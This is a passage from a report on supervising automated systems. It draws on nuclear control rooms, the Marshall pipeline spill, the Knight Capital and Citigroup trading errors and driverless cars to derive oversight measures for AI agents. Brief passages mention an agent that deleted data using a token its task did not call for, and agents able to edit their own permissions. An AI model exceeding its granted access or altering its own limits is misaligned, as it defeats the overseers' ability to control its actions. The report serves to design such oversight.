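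The prosecution probably did little to change the incentives that had made her breach more likely. Uber saved one operator's wages per car by switching to solo testing, and convicting the remaining operator does not make that saving less attractive. In the Peach Bottom reactor case, by contrast, regulators penalised the company as well as the people in the control room.

### Shared fault in Benavides v. Tesla

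A civil case in Florida shows that a court can hold both a driver and a manufacturer responsible for the same lapse of attention. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo with Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, which requires the driver to keep watching the road. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV and the two people standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, aged 22, and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

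In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33% responsible for a fatal Autopilot crash. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) lists compensation of $19.5 million to Benavides Leon's estate and $23.1 million to Angulo, plus $200 million in punitive damages. In February 2026, trial judge Beth Bloom refused Tesla's request to overturn the verdict, saying the evidence "more than supports" it, according to Insurance Journal (2026).

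McGee's lapse resembles Vasquez's, but Vasquez was an employee whose working conditions Uber controlled, while McGee was a customer in his own car. If anything, Uber had more power over its driver than Tesla had over McGee. The Florida case was also about product liability, so the verdict did not establish that Tesla had a duty to watch anyone. It did show that a jury can blame a driver for looking away and still make the manufacturer pay, which gives manufacturers a financial reason to design for drivers who look away.

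Tesla has appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), which filed a brief with other business groups on 9 July, lists the case as pending. The Chamber objects to what it sees as a new legal duty to fit cars with features that are not industry standard. The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that the punitive award has no legal basis, because Tesla did nothing reprehensible and the jury found the driver primarily responsible.

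These objections concern different parts of the verdict. If the court accepts the Chamber's argument about product liability, Tesla may owe nothing. A challenge to the punitive award alone would leave intact the division of fault, which put most of it on Tesla's customer. Florida, Alabama and Georgia have asked the court to reject the whole judgment or, failing that, to limit punitive damages to three times the compensation, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. That limit would be about $128 million, based on Tesla's $42.6 million in compensation, so Tesla would still owe roughly $170 million in total.

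## Control rooms at the Peach Bottom reactor and on the Marshall pipeline

Nuclear regulators can act on inattention before it causes an accident, whereas Arizona prosecuted a safety driver only after a pedestrian had died. In March 1987, regulators shut down the Peach Bottom nuclear plant in Pennsylvania because control room staff were sleeping on duty. The law already required those staff to watch the reactors, so their inattention was itself a breach.

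But attention alone is not enough. When an oil pipeline burst in Marshall, Michigan, in July 2010, alarms appeared in its control room within seconds, and staff on three shifts discussed what was wrong with the line. They learned of the rupture more than 17 hours later, when a gas company worker phoned to say there was oil in a creek.

### Who has to be at the controls

The duty to watch is a condition of each plant's licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Under section 50.54(k) of the NRC's regulations, a licensed operator must be at the controls whenever the reactor is running. Section 50.54(m) requires a plant with one running reactor to have at least two operators and two senior operators, who may direct the work of others, on every shift. One senior operator must be in the control room, with another licensed person at the controls. The NRC also bars the company from letting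 unlicensed people work the controls.

A separate set of rules, Part 55, governs the individual operator's licence. The licence is not transferable and covers only the controls it names at a single plant, according to *Subpart F—Licenses* in the eCFR, the US government's online edition of federal regulations. To keep it active, the holder must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts each quarter, according to FindLaw, so an operator who has spent months in an office job cannot go straight back to the controls.

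The NRC licenses both the company and the operator, so it can take away the company's permission to run the plant or the licence that the operator's job depends on.

An inspector can easily check that operators are present, but it is harder to judge whether they are paying attention. In *Information Notice No. 87-21* (1987), the NRC expects operators to be alert, stay in their area until someone relieves them, and pay particular attention to the instruments there. Companies should keep television, games and unrelated reading out of the control room.

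### How the NRC found operators asleep

Peach Bottom had two working reactors, which Philadelphia Electric ran from a shared control room. On 24 March 1987, the NRC's regional office received a report that operators were sleeping on duty. The Los Angeles Times (1991) attributes the report to an anonymous tip from a plant worker. The NRC responded by sending inspectors to watch the operators. The roster in Cowgill's *Peach Bottom Shift Inspection Watch List* (1987) starts on 27 March and generally lists an inspector in the control room at all hours. On 31 March, the NRC ordered the company to shut down Unit 3 within 36 hours. Unit 2 was already off for refuelling.

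Staff had been sleeping or otherwise inattentive at times for at least five months, particularly on the 11pm to 7am shift. At one point, a shift superintendent and three of the shift's four operators were asleep at the same time, according to NRC testimony relayed in the Los Angeles Times' *A-Plant Faces Record Fine of $1.25 Million*. Investigators also heard that operators had sometimes left the control room area unattended, as the NRC's executive director reported in *Proposed Enforcement Actions Against Philadelphia Electric Company* (Stello, 1988). Leaving it unattended would breach even a rule that only required operators to be present.

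Ordinary inspections had not exposed the practice, though there had been a warning. NRC testimony filed with Gutierrez's *Allegation of NRC Inspector Sleeping in Peach Bottom Control Room* (1987) describes a night in June 1985 when an inspector saw an operator at the panel with his eyes closed and his head tilted back. The operator denied being asleep and said he had been trying to make the inspector think he was. Gutierrez's own memo reports an unverified, third-hand claim that an operator had twice had to wake an NRC inspector.

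Twenty years later, guards at the same plant were sleeping on duty, and again an insider exposed it. *Naughty and Nice Nuclear Nappers* (Lochbaum, 2018) reports that the NRC received allegations in March 2007 and wrote to the plant's owner, Exelon, which replied that its guards were attentive. NRC inspectors also found them attentive in August. In September, a television station broadcast videos of guards asleep, including one from that August. The guard who had reported his colleagues was then suspended over "trustworthiness concerns". Lochbaum writes that Exelon was not fined, but POGO's *With Small Fine, NRC Doesn't Rise To Hold EXELON Accountable* reports a proposed penalty of $65,000.

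People behave differently when they know an inspector is there, so a visit can easily miss a habit that a colleague sees every night. Inspectors enforcing a duty to watch AI agents would have the same problem. Protecting employees who report breaches and keeping records that the deployer cannot edit would probably expose more breaches than occasional inspections.

### The fines and the shutdown

In August 1988, the NRC proposed a fine of $1.25 million for Philadelphia Electric, the largest in the agency's history. It also proposed fines of $500 to $1,000 for 33 current and former operators, the first civil penalties it had proposed for individual operators. It cited three others without fining them.

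The shutdown was far more expensive than the fine. Unit 2 stayed off until May 1989 and Unit 3 until that December. By the time the NRC agreed to a restart, the closure had cost the company about $250 million, including plant modifications, replacement power and the company's share of the fine, according to the Los Angeles Times' *NRC Grants a 2nd Chance to Plant Shut for Napping*. If a company had a 1% chance of getting caught, its expected cost would be $12,500 from such a fine but $2.5 million from such a shutdown, enough to pay for a good deal of supervision. The closest equivalent for AI agents would be an order to stop using an agent until its deployer had fixed the supervision.

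Individual operators received more lenient treatment. The NRC's *Notice of Violation and Proposed Imposition of Civil Penalty* (1988) to one shift supervisor proposed a $500 fine. The agency had considered suspending or revoking his licence but decided against it because he had completed a rehabilitation programme and because "pervasive and extended management failures" had contributed significantly to conditions at the plant. It warned him that he could lose his licence for a repeat violation.

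Slides filed with Gutierrez's memo list those failures. Philadelphia Electric had relied on inadequate staffing and excessive overtime, offered shift workers no route to promotion, and discouraged managers from holding individuals accountable. An operator who plays video games at a reactor panel is still at fault, but scheduling too few people for too many hours makes sleep on the night shift more likely. The NRC penalized both kinds of fault.

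Before the restart, the company replaced the plant's entire chain of operations managers and retrained the operators who stayed. It also replaced the control room's high-backed chairs with less comfortable ones. Lochbaum reports that the NRC limited operators to 16 hours of work in any 24-hour period and 60 hours in any week. These limits reduce fatigue, but even rested operators are subject to the vigilance decrement.

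### Reactors that depend less on people

The NRC's Part 53, a newer set of rules for licensing reactors, links staffing to how much a plant's safety depends on its operators. It sorts plants by whether the design meets five criteria, which in essence require the company to show that the plant can keep the public safe in an accident without anyone having to act (eCFR). A plant that doesn't meet the criteria is an "interaction-dependent-mitigation facility". Its owner must submit a staffing plan that justifies the proposed number, positions and qualifications of its operators.

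A plant that meets the criteria can use "generally licensed reactor operators", who hold a lighter licence. Under the eCFR, their responsibilities still include approving an emergency departure from the plant's licence conditions when public safety requires it.

Part 53 therefore relaxes the rules on who watches a reactor and how many people are needed, but permission to use a smaller or differently qualified crew does not allow a plant to leave the reactor unwatched. Flexibility on crew size is not entirely new, since the NRC's *FAQs for New Reactor Operator Licensing* covers requests for exemptions from the minimum crew in section 50.54(m).

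Under this approach, a company that wants fewer supervisors must first justify this to the regulator with evidence about the machine. A deployer of payment agents, for instance, might have to show that the bank holds every transfer to a new account for a day, or that automatic limits block a large payment before a person could react.

### Seventeen hours at Marshall

Enbridge ran Line 6B, its crude oil pipeline across Michigan, from a control room in Edmonton, Canada. Each controller there was responsible for several pipelines, and the one responsible for Line 6B had three others. The most detailed account of the accident is the NTSB's *Enbridge Incorporated Hazardous Liquid Pipeline Rupture and Release* (2012).

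| Eastern time | Event |
|---|---|
| 25 July, 5.58pm | The pipe bursts during a planned shutdown. Three alarms appear almost at once |
| By 6.05pm | A leak alarm sounds. An analyst blames a vapour bubble, and the alarm clears |
| 8pm to 8.30pm | A new shift takes over. Its controller later says nobody told him about the alarms |
| 9.25pm | A resident phones 911 about a very strong smell |
| 26 July, 4.04am to 5.03am | Staff restart the line and pump for an hour, despite repeated leak alarms |
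| 7.20am to 7.52am | They restart it again, and the leak alarms return |
| 10.16am | A regional manager sees no need to send someone to walk the line, and accepts a third restart |
| 11.17am | A gas company worker phones to report oil in a creek |
| 11.18am | Staff close valves on both sides of the rupture |

In terms of the timing condition, noticing took seconds and stopping took about a minute. Understanding took more than 17 hours.

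The spill came to 843,444 gallons (about 3.2 million litres), and 81% of it entered the pipe during the two restarts. The first restart began ten hours after the rupture, so a correct diagnosis in that time would have prevented about four-fifths of the spill. About 320 people reported symptoms consistent with exposure to crude oil, and by July 2012 the clean-up had cost more than $767 million.

### Why the staff disbelieved the alarms

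Enbridge's leak detection software compared the expected flow in each section of pipe with the metered flow, and a large mismatch set off an alarm. A leak could cause a mismatch, but so could column separation, in which oil at low pressure turns to vapour and leaves a gap in the liquid. The software was known to be unreliable during column separation.

A burst pipe also loses oil and leaves a gap, so a rupture can look like column separation. The analysts decided the gap was harmless, which gave them a reason to dismiss every later alarm as an error by unreliable software. This was the opposite of automation bias, because the staff distrusted a correct alarm.

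Other evidence should have made them reconsider. Column separation is most common at high points, but the land around the rupture was fairly flat. By 5am, the controller was pumping in about 396,000 gallons an hour, but the terminal at the far end had received only 71,062 gallons since the restart. He told a colleague there that either the line had drained during the shutdown "or else I'm leaking".

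Controllers had the authority to stop the line without fear of punishment. But the night shift deferred to the analyst, whose job was only to judge whether the software was working. He called the alarm false and proposed pumping harder, and an on-call supervisor approved the second restart. The NTSB concluded that the analyst had become the team's leader in practice. Enbridge had never trained controllers, analysts and shift leads together, and its simulators did not reproduce the leak software's alarms. It also did not regularly test the technical skills of analysts or shift leads.

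Enbridge already had a rule for this situation. In 1991, its staff had mistaken another rupture for column separation and instrument error, and kept pumping for more than an hour. The company then required staff to shut the line down if they could not explain or correct an abnormal reading within ten minutes. This is a good rule for staff who are confused, because they don't have to work out the cause before stopping.

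On the night of the Marshall spill, a shift lead did not apply Enbridge's ten-minute shutdown rule and used a draft procedure that allowed extra time to refill a line known to contain a gap. He estimated that refilling would take 20 minutes, but the line ran for almost an hour. The restarts released about 7,500 gallons a minute on average, so a shutdown after ten minutes, with no second attempt, would have limited the oil they released to very roughly 75,000 gallons instead of 683,000. A coding agent's harness could similarly pause the agent if its supervisor has not explained a warning within a set time. Software would need to enforce this rule, because Enbridge's staff persuaded themselves not to follow a written one.

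Better monitoring would not have prevented the rupture itself. The pipe failed because of corrosion and cracks, including defects that a 2005 inspection had detected and Enbridge had not repaired. The NTSB blamed "pervasive organizational failures" at the company for both the rupture and the long release. It also criticised weak regulation by the federal Pipeline and Hazardous Materials Safety Administration (PHMSA).

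Fox News reported that PHMSA proposed a record civil penalty of $3.7 million in July 2012. That was less than 0.5% of the clean-up cost at the time. It was only one regulator's penalty, but this suggests that paying for the damage gave Enbridge a much stronger financial reason to improve than the fine did.

### What the pipeline rules demand of the employer

PHMSA had published its control room rule, *Pipeline Safety* (PHMSA, 2009), almost eight months before the spill, but companies did not have to put it into practice until 2011 and 2012, as PHMSA's *Control Room Management* shows. Section 192.631 of the federal pipeline regulations covers gas, and section 195.446 covers oil and other hazardous liquids. The two sections share the same headings, and both use "operator" to mean the company and "controller" to mean the person at the screen.

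Section 195.446 of the eCFR, *Control room management*, places the duties on the company. Several of them cover things that went wrong at Marshall.

| Problem at Marshall | What the company must now do |
|---|---|
| An analyst outside the chain of command effectively decided what to do | Define the role and qualifications of anyone who can direct or overrule a controller |
| The night controller said he had not heard about the earlier alarms | Record shift changes and set out what information staff must pass on |
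| Staff assumed that the leak alarm was false | Review safety alarms for accuracy, and identify false ones every month |
| Controllers had never practised with the leak software's alarms | Train them to recognise abnormal conditions, on a simulator or in a tabletop exercise |
| Controllers, analysts and shift leads trained separately | Train them as a team (since January 2018, following an NTSB recommendation) |

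The company must also set shifts that leave controllers enough time off for eight hours of continuous sleep, and cap their working hours. It must keep records showing that it complied and document why any departure from its procedures was necessary for safety.

The principle behind these rules is that an employer must make it possible for controllers to keep watch. A company has to give them working instruments, enough rest, and clear authority to act, and cannot comply just by telling them to be careful. A similar rule for the accounts clerk who supervises payment agents would require the employer to provide the supplier's verified bank details, say who may overrule the clerk's decision to stop a payment, and let the clerk practise on forged invoices.

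This also makes breaches easier to prove. An inspector can show that a company scheduled a controller for too many hours or skipped its monthly alarm review much more easily than that the controller's mind wandered. But a company can keep perfect records and still have a control room that performs badly, so an inspector would also need to test the staff, for example by running a simulated leak.

### How many alerts one person can handle

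Section 195.446 requires companies to check at least once a year that controllers have "sufficient time to analyze and react to incoming alarms". It does not set a maximum number of alarms, but industry guidance does. The best-known figures come from EEMUA 191, a guide by an association of industrial equipment users, and ISA-18.2, a standard from the International Society of Automation. Both treat an average of about 6 alarms an hour as acceptable for one person, and about 12 an hour as the most they can manage. More than ten alarms in ten minutes count as a flood, in which people are likely to miss something important.

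The same figures give a rough limit on how many AI agents one person can supervise. Suppose each agent makes 100 tool calls an hour, and its harness alerts the supervisor only to irreversible ones. If these make up 0.8% of calls, as in Anthropic's sample, each agent produces 0.8 alerts an hour. One person could then supervise about 7 agents comfortably and 15 at most. A clerk with forty agents would receive 32 alerts an hour, almost three times the upper limit. If every tool call produced an alert, a single agent would produce 100 an hour, too many for one person to keep up with.

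These limits may be too generous for agents because they are rules of thumb for industrial plants, where the response to an alarm can be as simple as adjusting a valve. A supervisor who needs 17 minutes to understand an alert, decide what to do and stop the agent, as in the earlier 45-minute example, can handle only three alerts an hour. At that rate, one supervisor could watch only about four agents.

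Averages can also hide bursts of alarms. At Marshall, at least 11 alarms reached the controller within about five minutes of the rupture, enough to count as a flood. Calls to Enbridge's leak analysts, however, averaged only 1.6 to 4.2 per 12-hour shift that year, so the analysts had time to investigate the alarm, but they still misread it. The controller's display did not help, because it used the same sound for every alarm, whether routine or urgent.

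## Automated trading at Knight Capital and Citigroup

The staff at Marshall had hours to work out what was wrong, but people who supervise trading software may have only seconds. On 1 August 2012, software at the US broker Knight Capital mistakenly made about 1,500 trades a second for 45 minutes while staff looked for the cause. Financial regulators have long experience of software that acts faster than its supervisors, and they require automatic limits as well as human monitoring. These limits block a bad order before it leaves the firm.

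### The server that Knight missed

Knight handled about a tenth of trading in listed US shares. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US share trading, reconstructed the failure in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

The fault was in SMARS, Knight's order router, which split large "parent" orders into smaller "child" orders for exchanges to fill. An old router function, Power Peg, had a counter that stopped it from sending child orders once the parent order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on its servers. In 2005, Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not test whether Power Peg still worked.

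In July 2012, Knight installed new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme due to start on 1 August. The new code was supposed to replace Power Peg, and it reused the flag that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician missed one of the router's eight servers when copying the new code. Nobody checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a check.

Between about 8.01am on 1 August and the market's opening at 9.30am, one of Knight's systems sent staff 97 automated emails that mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff did not usually read them. If staff had acted on the first emails, they would have had almost an hour and a half to find the fault before it could do any damage, far more time than anyone had once trading began.

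After the market opened, the eighth server processed 212 customer orders with Power Peg. Without a working counter, it kept sending child orders long after it had filled the parent orders. Over about 45 minutes, Knight made 4 million trades in 154 stocks, covering more than 397 million shares. It ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in some companies and had sold about $3.15 billion more than it owned in others. Getting out of these positions cost it over $460 million.

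In 37 of the stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half of all trading. As a result, some other investors got better prices than they otherwise would have, and others got worse ones.

### What an earlier stop would have saved

If the loss built up at a constant rate, it came to about $10.2 million a minute:

$460 million ÷ 45 minutes ≈ $10.2 million per minute

At that rate, stopping trading after five minutes would have limited the loss to about $51 million and saved about $409 million. Under Enbridge's rule of shutting down when a problem remains unexplained after ten minutes, Knight would still have lost about $102 million.

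The actual rate of loss varied. The total depended on the prices at which Knight later closed its positions, and staff trying to fix the error made it worse partway through. They removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which activated Power Peg on those as well. Knight therefore probably lost less per minute than average early on, and stopping at minute 5 might have saved more than the calculated amount.

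When the market opened, senior staff at Knight saw a large position building up in an internal account. As at Marshall, people noticed the problem quickly but took too long to understand it. Their monitoring tool, PMON, did not send alerts or show each account's limit, and it lagged when trading was heavy. The account also held positions from several sources, so staff could not quickly tell where the new ones were coming from.

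Knight had set a $2 million limit on that account but had not connected the limit to anything that could stop an order. Knight's unwanted positions grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second, so a working limit would have halted the trading in roughly the first second, faster than any human supervisor could have.

Staff could still have disconnected SMARS from the market without knowing what was wrong with it. Knight had no procedure for when to do this, so staff looked for the bug while the router was still trading. The SEC concluded that they had needed clear guidance on when to disconnect it.

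The SEC fined Knight $12 million, about as much as the firm had lost every 70 seconds during the incident, and required it to hire an independent consultant to review its controls. According to the SEC (2013), this was the first enforcement action under its market access rule. The rule had already applied to Knight for more than a year, and the firm's controls had been inadequate for all of that time, but the SEC penalized it only after the loss.

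An earlier mistake should have prompted a wider review. In October 2011, one of Knight's trading desks accidentally used test data to generate real price quotes, which cost the firm nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system but did not ask whether its other systems could send bad orders too.

### Citigroup's $444 billion basket

Citigroup had many more automatic controls than Knight when one of its London traders made a mistake ten years later. Two British regulators fined the bank and published detailed accounts, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) in its *Final Notice* (2024) and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) in its own *Final Notice* (2024). The FCA supervises how financial firms behave, and the PRA supervises whether large ones are run safely.

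On 2 May 2022, a public holiday in the UK, a Citigroup trader wanted to sell a basket of European shares worth $58 million. The order screen had separate fields for the basket's value and the number of units, and the trader typed 58 million into the units field. Each unit was worth about $7,684, so the basket came to roughly $444 billion, spread across 349 stocks.

The trader checked the size but looked at a field that was wrong. A data feed was down, so the software used a price of −1 instead of the real one and displayed a value of −58,000,000, which looked like the number the trader expected. Other fields on the same screen showed the correct total.

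At 8.56am, a pop-up listed 711 warnings, but only the first 18 were visible without scrolling, and reading them all would have meant going through 40 screens. According to the PRA, 65 were hard blocks, which a trader cannot override, and the rest were soft blocks. The trader overrode all the soft blocks together without scrolling down, then clicked "OK" on another pop-up to give final confirmation of an order worth about $196 billion.

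Prior approval failed here even though the order could easily have waited. The same person made the mistake and approved the order, and the software let them dismiss hundreds of warnings with one click. Approval fatigue, which also affects people who supervise AI agents, may have played a part, though neither regulator identified it as a factor.

The hard blocks and later automatic controls stopped most of the basket, as the FCA's figures show.

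| What happened to the basket | Stock orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| The trader created it | 349 | $444 billion |
| Hard blocks cancelled part of it | 58 | $248 billion |
| The trading system rejected more on arrival | 7 | $7 billion |
| Controls suspended more after trading began | 242 | $163 billion |
| Nothing blocked the remainder | 42 | $24.6 billion |

In total, automatic controls blocked or suspended about 94% of the basket's value. The trader had also chosen an algorithm that spread the sales over the rest of the day, which slowed the harm. Citigroup had sold $1.4 billion of shares by the time the trader cancelled everything at 9.10am, and it lost $48 million. An index of European shares outside the UK fell by just over 4% within five minutes of the start of trading.

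A hard block on the total value of a basket would have prevented the incident. Citigroup's equivalent desk in New York had had one since 2013, and its limit was $4 billion in 2022. The London desk had only a soft block, set at $100 million. Its warning did not show the basket's value because of the missing data, and it was at the bottom of the list of 711 warnings. A $4 billion hard block would have cancelled the mistaken basket but allowed a $58 million trade. Citigroup added a hard block eleven days after the incident.

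### Why Citigroup's monitoring staff missed it

Citigroup also employed people to watch trading in real time. The desk that monitored orders from the bank's own traders was short-staffed, with one job vacant for a year. Its staff were on leave that morning, so at 8.48am, eight minutes before the mistaken order, it handed its monitoring over to a desk that normally watched orders from outside clients.

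Starting at 8.56am and 40 seconds, the trading system produced 284 alerts in six seconds, one for each unusually large order. That was a flood by the standards of industrial control rooms, but the monitoring screen showed that all the alerts came from one trader, so a person did not have to investigate each one separately. The covering desk did not escalate the alerts. It spent part of the next few minutes phoning other trading desks and reading the news to find out why the market was falling.

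Another team monitored trading for signs of a disorderly market. Its software filtered out 226 of the 234 suspension alerts the team should have received. The team emailed the covering desk at 9.31am, about 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the order. Nobody replied, and the team followed up four hours later.

At 9.07am, while checking something else, the trader saw on a risk screen that the desk had sold far more than it should have. The trader identified the order and, after several attempts, cancelled it about three and a half minutes later.

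Citigroup sold an average of about $100 million of shares a minute. Assuming a constant rate of selling, the bank would have sold roughly $360 million instead of $1.4 billion if the covering desk had acted on the alerts immediately and then taken as long as the trader did to find and cancel the order. Much of the fall in the market might have happened anyway.

In 2024, the FCA fined Citigroup £27.8 million and the PRA fined it £33.9 million. Together, the fines were larger than the trading loss, whereas Knight's fine was less than 3% of its loss. The FCA based its fine on revenue rather than damage. It started with 15% of the £480.8 million that the relevant trading desks had earned since May 2013, when New York got the block that London lacked. It reduced that amount by 45% after weighing aggravating factors, such as earlier fines, against mitigating ones, such as the bank's efforts to fix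 the problem. It then cut the remainder by 30% because the bank settled early. A regulator could use this method when a firm has skipped supervision but nobody has been hurt yet.

Regulators imposed all of these penalties on the firms. The SEC did not name the technician who missed a server at Knight, and the British regulators did not name the trader. Prosecutors in the Tempe case charged the safety driver rather than the company.

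### What the rules require

The SEC adopted its market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, in 2010. In *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010), it applied the rule to any broker with direct access to an exchange or similar trading system. The broker must have controls that are "reasonably designed" to manage the risks of that access. Before an order leaves the firm, automatic checks must be able to block it for any of these reasons:

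- it would take a customer or the broker over a preset limit on credit or capital
- its price or size is outside set limits, either by itself or together with other orders over a short period
- it appears to duplicate another order.

The position of these checks matters. Knight had checks in the systems that passed orders to SMARS, but not enough between SMARS and the exchanges. For example, it could have compared the 212 orders that entered SMARS on 1 August with the millions that left it.

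Brokers must also review their controls regularly, and the chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply with the rule. FINRA, which oversees US brokers, explains on its *Market Access Rule* page that firms base this certification on periodic tests of the controls. In March 2012, Knight's chief executive signed a certificate saying only that the firm had "processes" to comply. The SEC treated this as a breach even though the wording was an honest mistake.

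The European rules in *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) go further, because they explicitly require people to watch automated trading. The UK kept its own version of the regulation after leaving the EU, and the duties in that version apply from a trading algorithm's launch to an emergency stop.

Before a firm launches a new algorithm or a substantial update, someone chosen by senior management must authorise it. The firm must also test it away from live systems and set limits on what it can trade. It must record who made each important software change and who approved it.

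Automatic controls must block orders with an abnormal price, value or volume before they reach an exchange, and limit how many messages the firm sends there. The firm must also limit how many times a trading strategy can repeat. Once a strategy reaches that limit, the system switches off until a designated employee turns it back on.

A firm must monitor all its algorithmic trading in real time. Its systems must produce an alert within five seconds of a relevant event, and staff must respond "in a timely manner". Exchanges and other trading venues must also produce alerts within five seconds, according to the FCA's *Article 12 General monitoring obligations*.

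In an emergency, the firm must be able to cancel any or all of its unfilled orders immediately. The regulation calls this "kill functionality". It cannot reverse trades that have already happened.

The firm owes the duty to watch, but it has to assign the work to at least two parties. One is the trader in charge of the algorithm, and the other is the risk management function or an independent control team that does not report to the trader and can challenge them. The second party helps because the trader may share the mistake that caused the problem. Citigroup's trader had checked the order and believed it was correct, so an independent person should have had a better chance of noticing the error.

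If Knight had traded and lost money at a constant rate, it would have made about 7,400 trades and lost about $850,000 in the five seconds before the alert appeared. If someone then took a minute to press the stop button, the loss would have reached about $11 million. At Citigroup, the trading system produced its alerts within seconds, and the delay came afterwards. The regulation sets a precise deadline for the software's alert but not for the person's response, which should be as fast as the problem requires.

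### What is left for a person to do

If a supervisor who is supposed to stop bad orders falls asleep, the orders go through. An order blocked by an automatic limit stays blocked until someone releases it, so an inattentive supervisor causes a delay instead of a loss.

The person still has to decide whether to release a blocked order. The EU regulation allows a firm to release one only for a specific trade, temporarily and in exceptional circumstances. The risk management function must verify the decision, and a designated individual must authorise it. This is a much better safeguard than a trader overriding hundreds of warnings alone, and it is practical because people have to review only the exceptions.

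Someone also has to set the limits and keep them up to date. Citigroup had a control that suspended trading in a stock if its price moved by 5% after the order arrived. In March 2020, when the pandemic made prices volatile, the bank raised this limit to 15%, probably to avoid interrupting legitimate trades. It did not review the change until after the 2022 incident. The FCA found that a 5% limit would have suspended more of the mistaken orders.

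Limits are also weak if the people they restrict can change them. The PRA found that between January 2020 and February 2021, Citigroup's equity derivatives traders changed a limit on order size in another system 985 times without the approval the bank's policy required. An AI agent that can edit its own permissions creates the same problem.

A hard limit can cause damage if it leaves a firm with only half of the trade it intended. In May 2018, Citigroup wanted to buy and sell the same 3,516,027 shares to move a client's holding from another bank. The exchange rejected both orders because they were too large. Staff saw the rejected purchase, split it in two and submitted an order for 2 million shares. They did not see the rejected sale until the auction had closed. The unmatched purchase pushed up the share price, and Citigroup lost $2.7 million when the price fell back the next morning.

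AI agents can similarly get stuck halfway through a task. Suppose an agent is moving customer records to a new database, and a limit stops it after it has deleted the old copies but before it has saved the new ones. The person who reviews the stop has to see both steps, or they may make things worse. The EU regulation addresses this problem in trading by requiring firms to be able to shut down an algorithm without disrupting the market.

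### Regulators' statements on AI in trading

The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU's financial markets regulator, updated its guidance on algorithmic trading in February 2026. Its *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) draws on a 2024 review of firms' automatic limits. Deloitte's *Mind the Gaps* describes that review as a response to the 2022 flash crash in the Nordic countries, presumably the one that coincided with Citigroup's order.

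The briefing covers the use of AI in trading and how the trading rules fit with the EU AI Act. It also clarifies that trading can count as algorithmic even when people are involved. According to JD Supra's *ESMA supervisory briefing on algorithmic trading in the EU*, trading qualifies if an algorithm determines just one order parameter, such as price, unless the algorithm only routes orders or processes completed trades. A firm therefore can't avoid the duties by having a person click "approve" on whatever an AI model suggests. The briefing is not binding, as CMS's *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* notes, but the regulation behind it is.

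The Bank of England has more openly doubted human supervision. Its deputy governor, Sarah Breeden, said in a 2026 speech that relying on a human in the loop for every agent action is "unlikely to be realistic", according to Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns*. She said financial firms were mostly using autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research, but that this could change quickly.

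Breeden also worried that many agents might respond to the same event in the same way. Each firm's agent could stay within its own limits while all of them together caused a crash. A supervisor at one firm would see nothing unusual in that firm's orders. The Bank is therefore considering controls that would limit or stop trading across the market, and it is running simulations with the Bundesbank and the Bank for International Settlements to find out what makes agents behave alike.

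### From share orders to agents' actions

Automatic limits work well in trading partly because orders are uniform. Every order specifies what to trade, whether to buy or sell, and how much. Software can multiply the quantity by the price and compare the result with a limit, whatever the reason for the trade.

An AI agent's actions often have no common format or obvious size. An agent may delete a storage volume, answer a question on a forum or change who can open a file. The command that deletes an empty test database can look almost the same as the one that deletes a company's only copy of its customer records. Some trading controls still have useful equivalents for AI agents, but each leaves a gap.

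| Trading control | Possible version for an AI agent | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum order value | A cap on each payment | Harm that has no price, such as exposed private data |
| Limit on total exposure | A daily cap across all of a firm's payment agents | A single bad payment below the cap |
| Limit on repeated trades | A pause after a set number of deletions or emails | One disastrous deletion, as at PocketOS |
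| Comparison of orders going in and out | One payment for each approved invoice | Errors in open-ended tasks, such as "fix the server" |
| Kill function | Cancel pending actions and withdraw the agent's credentials | Anything the agent has already done |

Payments are the closest match to trading, because they have an amount, a recipient and a currency. But a cap on size would not stop the forged €40,000 invoice from the earlier example if the company regularly pays invoices that large. Knight and Citigroup made errors of quantity, whereas paying the invoice would send money to the wrong person. The price limit is a better model for that case because it compares an order with an outside reference. A bank or accounting system could likewise compare the account number on an invoice with the supplier's verified details and block the payment if they differ.

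It is also harder to find one place that all of an agent's actions must pass through. A broker can put its checks between its software and the exchange, but an agent may have several tools that reach the same system, and the PocketOS agent used a token that its task did not call for. A limit in the harness on one deletion tool won't help if the agent can send the command another way, so the company that receives the command also needs limits, such as Railway's delayed deletions. Trading venues similarly control the flow of orders from their members.

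Developers could make agents' actions easier to check by labeling each tool call with standard information, such as which system it affects, whether it could harm anyone outside the firm, and whether someone could undo it. The five classes of recoverability in *Can You Undo It?* could supply the last of these labels. The labels would have to come from a source that the agent can't alter, and software would need to block any action that lacks one. When Citigroup's software could not calculate the basket's value, it displayed a warning and let the trader continue.

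## Remote staff who supervise driverless cars

A driverless car can wait for a person's help, much as a share order that breaches a hard limit is held until someone releases it. If a fallen tree blocks its lane, the car can stop and alert a remote worker, who looks at the camera images and suggests a way past. The worker can ignore the cars that are driving without trouble.

A remote worker doesn't have to watch one car for a whole trip to catch a rare event, as the safety driver in the Tempe crash had to, because the car detects the problem, stops and sends a request for help. For the timing condition, this means the worker has much longer to understand the problem and decide what to do.

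A car may not detect that it needs help. Uber's car sounded its alert 0.2 seconds before impact, so a remote worker waiting for a request would have received it too late to act. Answering requests can replace continuous watching only if the car reliably detects situations it can't handle.

### Germany's duty to respond

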